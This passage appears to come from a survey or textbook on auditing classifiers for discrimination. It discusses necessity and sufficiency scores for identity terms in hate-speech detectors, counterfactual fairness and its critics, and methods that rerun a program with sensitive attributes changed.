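Text is easier to audit because a tester can change who a sentence is about by changing a word. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır et al., 2022) adapts the LEWIS definitions to classifiers that flag hate speech. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a flag, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because just mentioning women is harmless.

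To estimate necessity, they masked the word, sometimes together with others, and had a language model fill the gaps. The necessity score is the share of new texts that the classifier no longer flagged, with more weight on texts in which fewer words had changed. For sufficiency, they kept the word, replaced others, and compared the results with a baseline. They had trained the language model only on harmless text because it might otherwise have filled the gaps around "women" with more abuse, which the classifier would have been right to flag.

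One classifier correctly flagged both "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims, but for different reasons. In the first, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 and "women" had a sufficiency of 0.3. In the second, the classifier was reacting mainly to the word "Muslims", which had a sufficiency of 1, while "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.2.

Balkır and colleagues repeated this with six classifiers trained on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or abuse in general. They calculated sufficiency on openly hateful sentences about a group, then counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group, such as "I love" followed by the group's name.

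| Training data and label | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless texts flagged (%) | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2 | 0.81 | 78 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2 | 0.82 | 78 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2 | 0.74 | 78 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31 | 0.41 | 22 |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36 | 0.88 | 82 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42 | 0.88 | 96 |

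Across the 12 pairs of classifier and group, sufficiency has a correlation of 0.95 with wrong flags, compared with 0.76 for the average SHAP score and 0.62 for the average LIME score. The "Davidson, hate" classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, but LIME gave the word a slightly negative score. This is unusually good evidence for a sufficiency score, because the score was calculated on one set of sentences and predicted errors on another.

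The evidence for necessity is weaker. Balkır and colleagues expected classifiers with low necessity for identity terms to flag abuse aimed at anyone or anything. The "Founta, abuse" classifier, which had the lowest necessity for both groups, fits this pattern. It flagged 72% of abusive sentences about individuals and 37% of those about objects, such as cocktails. However, an abuse classifier should flag a sentence like "I will hurt you", so only the flagged sentences about objects are clear errors. The "Davidson, hate" classifier had almost as low a necessity for "women", at 0.58, but flagged only 2% of the sentences about objects.

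### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets the best-known causal standard for such audits. A predictor meets it if, for people with any given record, the distribution of outputs would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different. The comparison includes the attribute's effects on other variables. If the predictor is deterministic and uses only what is in the record, everyone with the same record gets the same decision, so the standard requires that changing the attribute would change nobody's decision.

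Removing an attribute such as race from a program's inputs does not guarantee that its decisions are fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges owners of red cars more because aggressive drivers prefer red. Members of one race also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively, so a model that uses only the colour overcharges members of that race. A linear model that uses both colour and race can correct for the preference, so adding race makes it fair.

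"Counterfactual Fairness" predicted first-year grades for 21,790 law students. Assuming that one of its own causal models was true, the paper found that a predictor with access to race and sex was unfair by race, and so was one without access. Neither was clearly unfair by sex, because sex had little effect on earlier grades or entrance scores in the causal model. Two predictors designed to be fair were slightly less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for the predictor that used race and sex.

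Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, considers counterfactual fairness too strict. For example, a driving-licence agency may fairly consider driving ability, even though it is reduced by severe visual impairment, a protected disability. Beigang would let a protected attribute affect the prediction only as much as it affects the real outcome. This requires measuring the attribute's effect on both the prediction and the outcome label.

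However, discrimination elsewhere may have affected the label. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. Under Beigang's rule, a lender could count the default against them, whereas counterfactual fairness forbids it. PNS can measure the effect in either case, but deciding which effects to permit is a moral choice.

### Effects that cancel

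Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply for loans, and a lender approves half of each. The approval rates give no sign of discrimination. But if each applicant's sex were different, the lender would reverse 120 of its decisions:

| | Approved only as a man | Approved only as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 rejected | 30 approved |
| Men | 30 approved | 30 rejected |

Changing sex would turn 60 rejections into approvals and 60 approvals into rejections, so the average effect of sex is zero. The PNS for approval is 0.06 both for being a man and for being a woman. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect can be zero even if half of the people suffer strong discrimination and the other half benefit from it.

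LEWIS would give sex a score of zero on all three measures, because under monotonicity they all depend on the difference between the two approval rates. Galhotra and colleagues state that a program is counterfactually fair if the necessity and sufficiency of the attribute are both zero. Even with the true scores, this is correct only if the auditor calculates them in both directions. With "man" as the favourable value, the scores count women the lender rejected and men it approved because of their sex, but omit the 30 women and 30 men in the last column.

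Effects in opposite directions may also occur in practice. Rho and colleagues estimated that if women were men, their probability of a high COMPAS score would rise by 8 to 47 points for those with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, but fall by 2 to 41 points for those with more than two prior offences and a felony charge. The raw difference between men and women was 6 points.

To clear a system, an auditor therefore needs a low upper bound on PNS in both directions; a lower bound of zero is not enough. The lender's approval rates alone are consistent with a PNS anywhere from 0 to 0.5 in each direction. If it is 0 in both, the lender ignores sex, but if it is 0.5 in both, changing the applicants' sex would reverse every decision.

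An auditor can narrow the bounds on PNS by dividing applicants by something that predicts the decision and that sex does not affect. If another lender approves 95% of applicants over 40 and 5% of younger ones, with no difference between men and women, PNS is at most 0.05 in each direction. That lender may still have to justify its treatment of younger applicants. Xie and Li's method could also use whatever else the auditor knows about the causal diagram.

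A low bound is less reassuring if approvals are rare. A lender that approves 2% of each sex has a PNS of at most 0.02 in either direction, even if every approval depends on the applicant's sex. An exact value near zero can also mislead, as in Urbaniak and colleagues' example of the bank that rejected Alice without checking her credit.

### Running the program twice

An auditor who can run the program can count changed decisions instead of relying on the bounds, at least for direct effects. Barach's method sets an applicant's sex, race and age group to the values of the advantaged groups, keeps features such as education and working hours fixed, and reruns the program. It flags every decision that changes. Because it checks each decision separately, changes in opposite directions do not cancel out.

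Barach tested the method on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, treating a predicted high income in Adult as a successful job application. On Adult, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed applicants, while a review based on group membership found 6%. But Barach defines a harmed applicant as one whose rejection is reversed in the second run. The test therefore shows how well the size of a change in score predicts a reversal that the same two runs already reveal. It does not compare the method with independent evidence of discrimination.

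The method also reassigns everyone to the advantaged groups, so it never tests how members of those groups would fare in another. Calculating PNS in both directions requires running the program with each value of the group attribute for every applicant. Education and working hours stay fixed, so the count leaves out any influence sex has through them. Correcting the flagged decisions brought the groups' selection rates closer together but did not meet the legal standard for parity. Barach attributes this shortfall to features such as education and working hours.

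Audits of learned representations usually test for association with the sensitive attribute. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) describes the usual aim as keeping the information a task needs while removing information about that attribute. Association does not settle whether the program uses the attribute. For example, the decisions of the lender with equal approval rates depend on sex, although nobody could guess an applicant's sex from them. Kusner and colleagues likewise say that a penalty for such associations is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

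No published audit appears to have calculated PNS for a sensitive attribute inside a learned representation. An auditor could do this with the ablation and patching methods for internal features if they could change the encoded attribute without changing much else.

### Can anyone set race or sex?

Some philosophers doubt that the probabilities in these audits mean anything. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss a program that refuses a mortgage to Nora, a Latina applicant. To ask whether it would have approved her if she had not been Latina, an auditor has to imagine a Nora who differs only in race. If race depends partly on family history and on how other people have treated her, it is unclear what that Nora would be like, or whether she would be the same person.

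Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that counterfactuals depend on which imagined situations count as similar to the real one. People can reasonably rank similarity in different ways and reach contradictory answers about the same decision. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that social categories often cannot be changed in the way these methods require.

Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, "setting race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even though nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by randomly assigning names to job applications.

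The objection has little force against tests that edit a record or a sentence, because anyone can see exactly what has changed when Barach changes the entry for sex or Balkır and colleagues replace the word "Muslims". The objection is much more serious for effects that pass through proxies. If one auditor assumed that Nora's income would have been different and another held it fixed, they would calculate different values of PNS, just as testers do when they remove a swear word in different ways. No further data about the program would settle which value is right.

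Auditors can still make such a number meaningful by stating which changes they mean, and Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask for these choices to be explicit. A test that changes the name on an application measures how a program responds to names. It does not show whether the applicant would have had the same schooling or work history had they been of another race, so a program that relies heavily on schooling and work history could pass the test perfectly.
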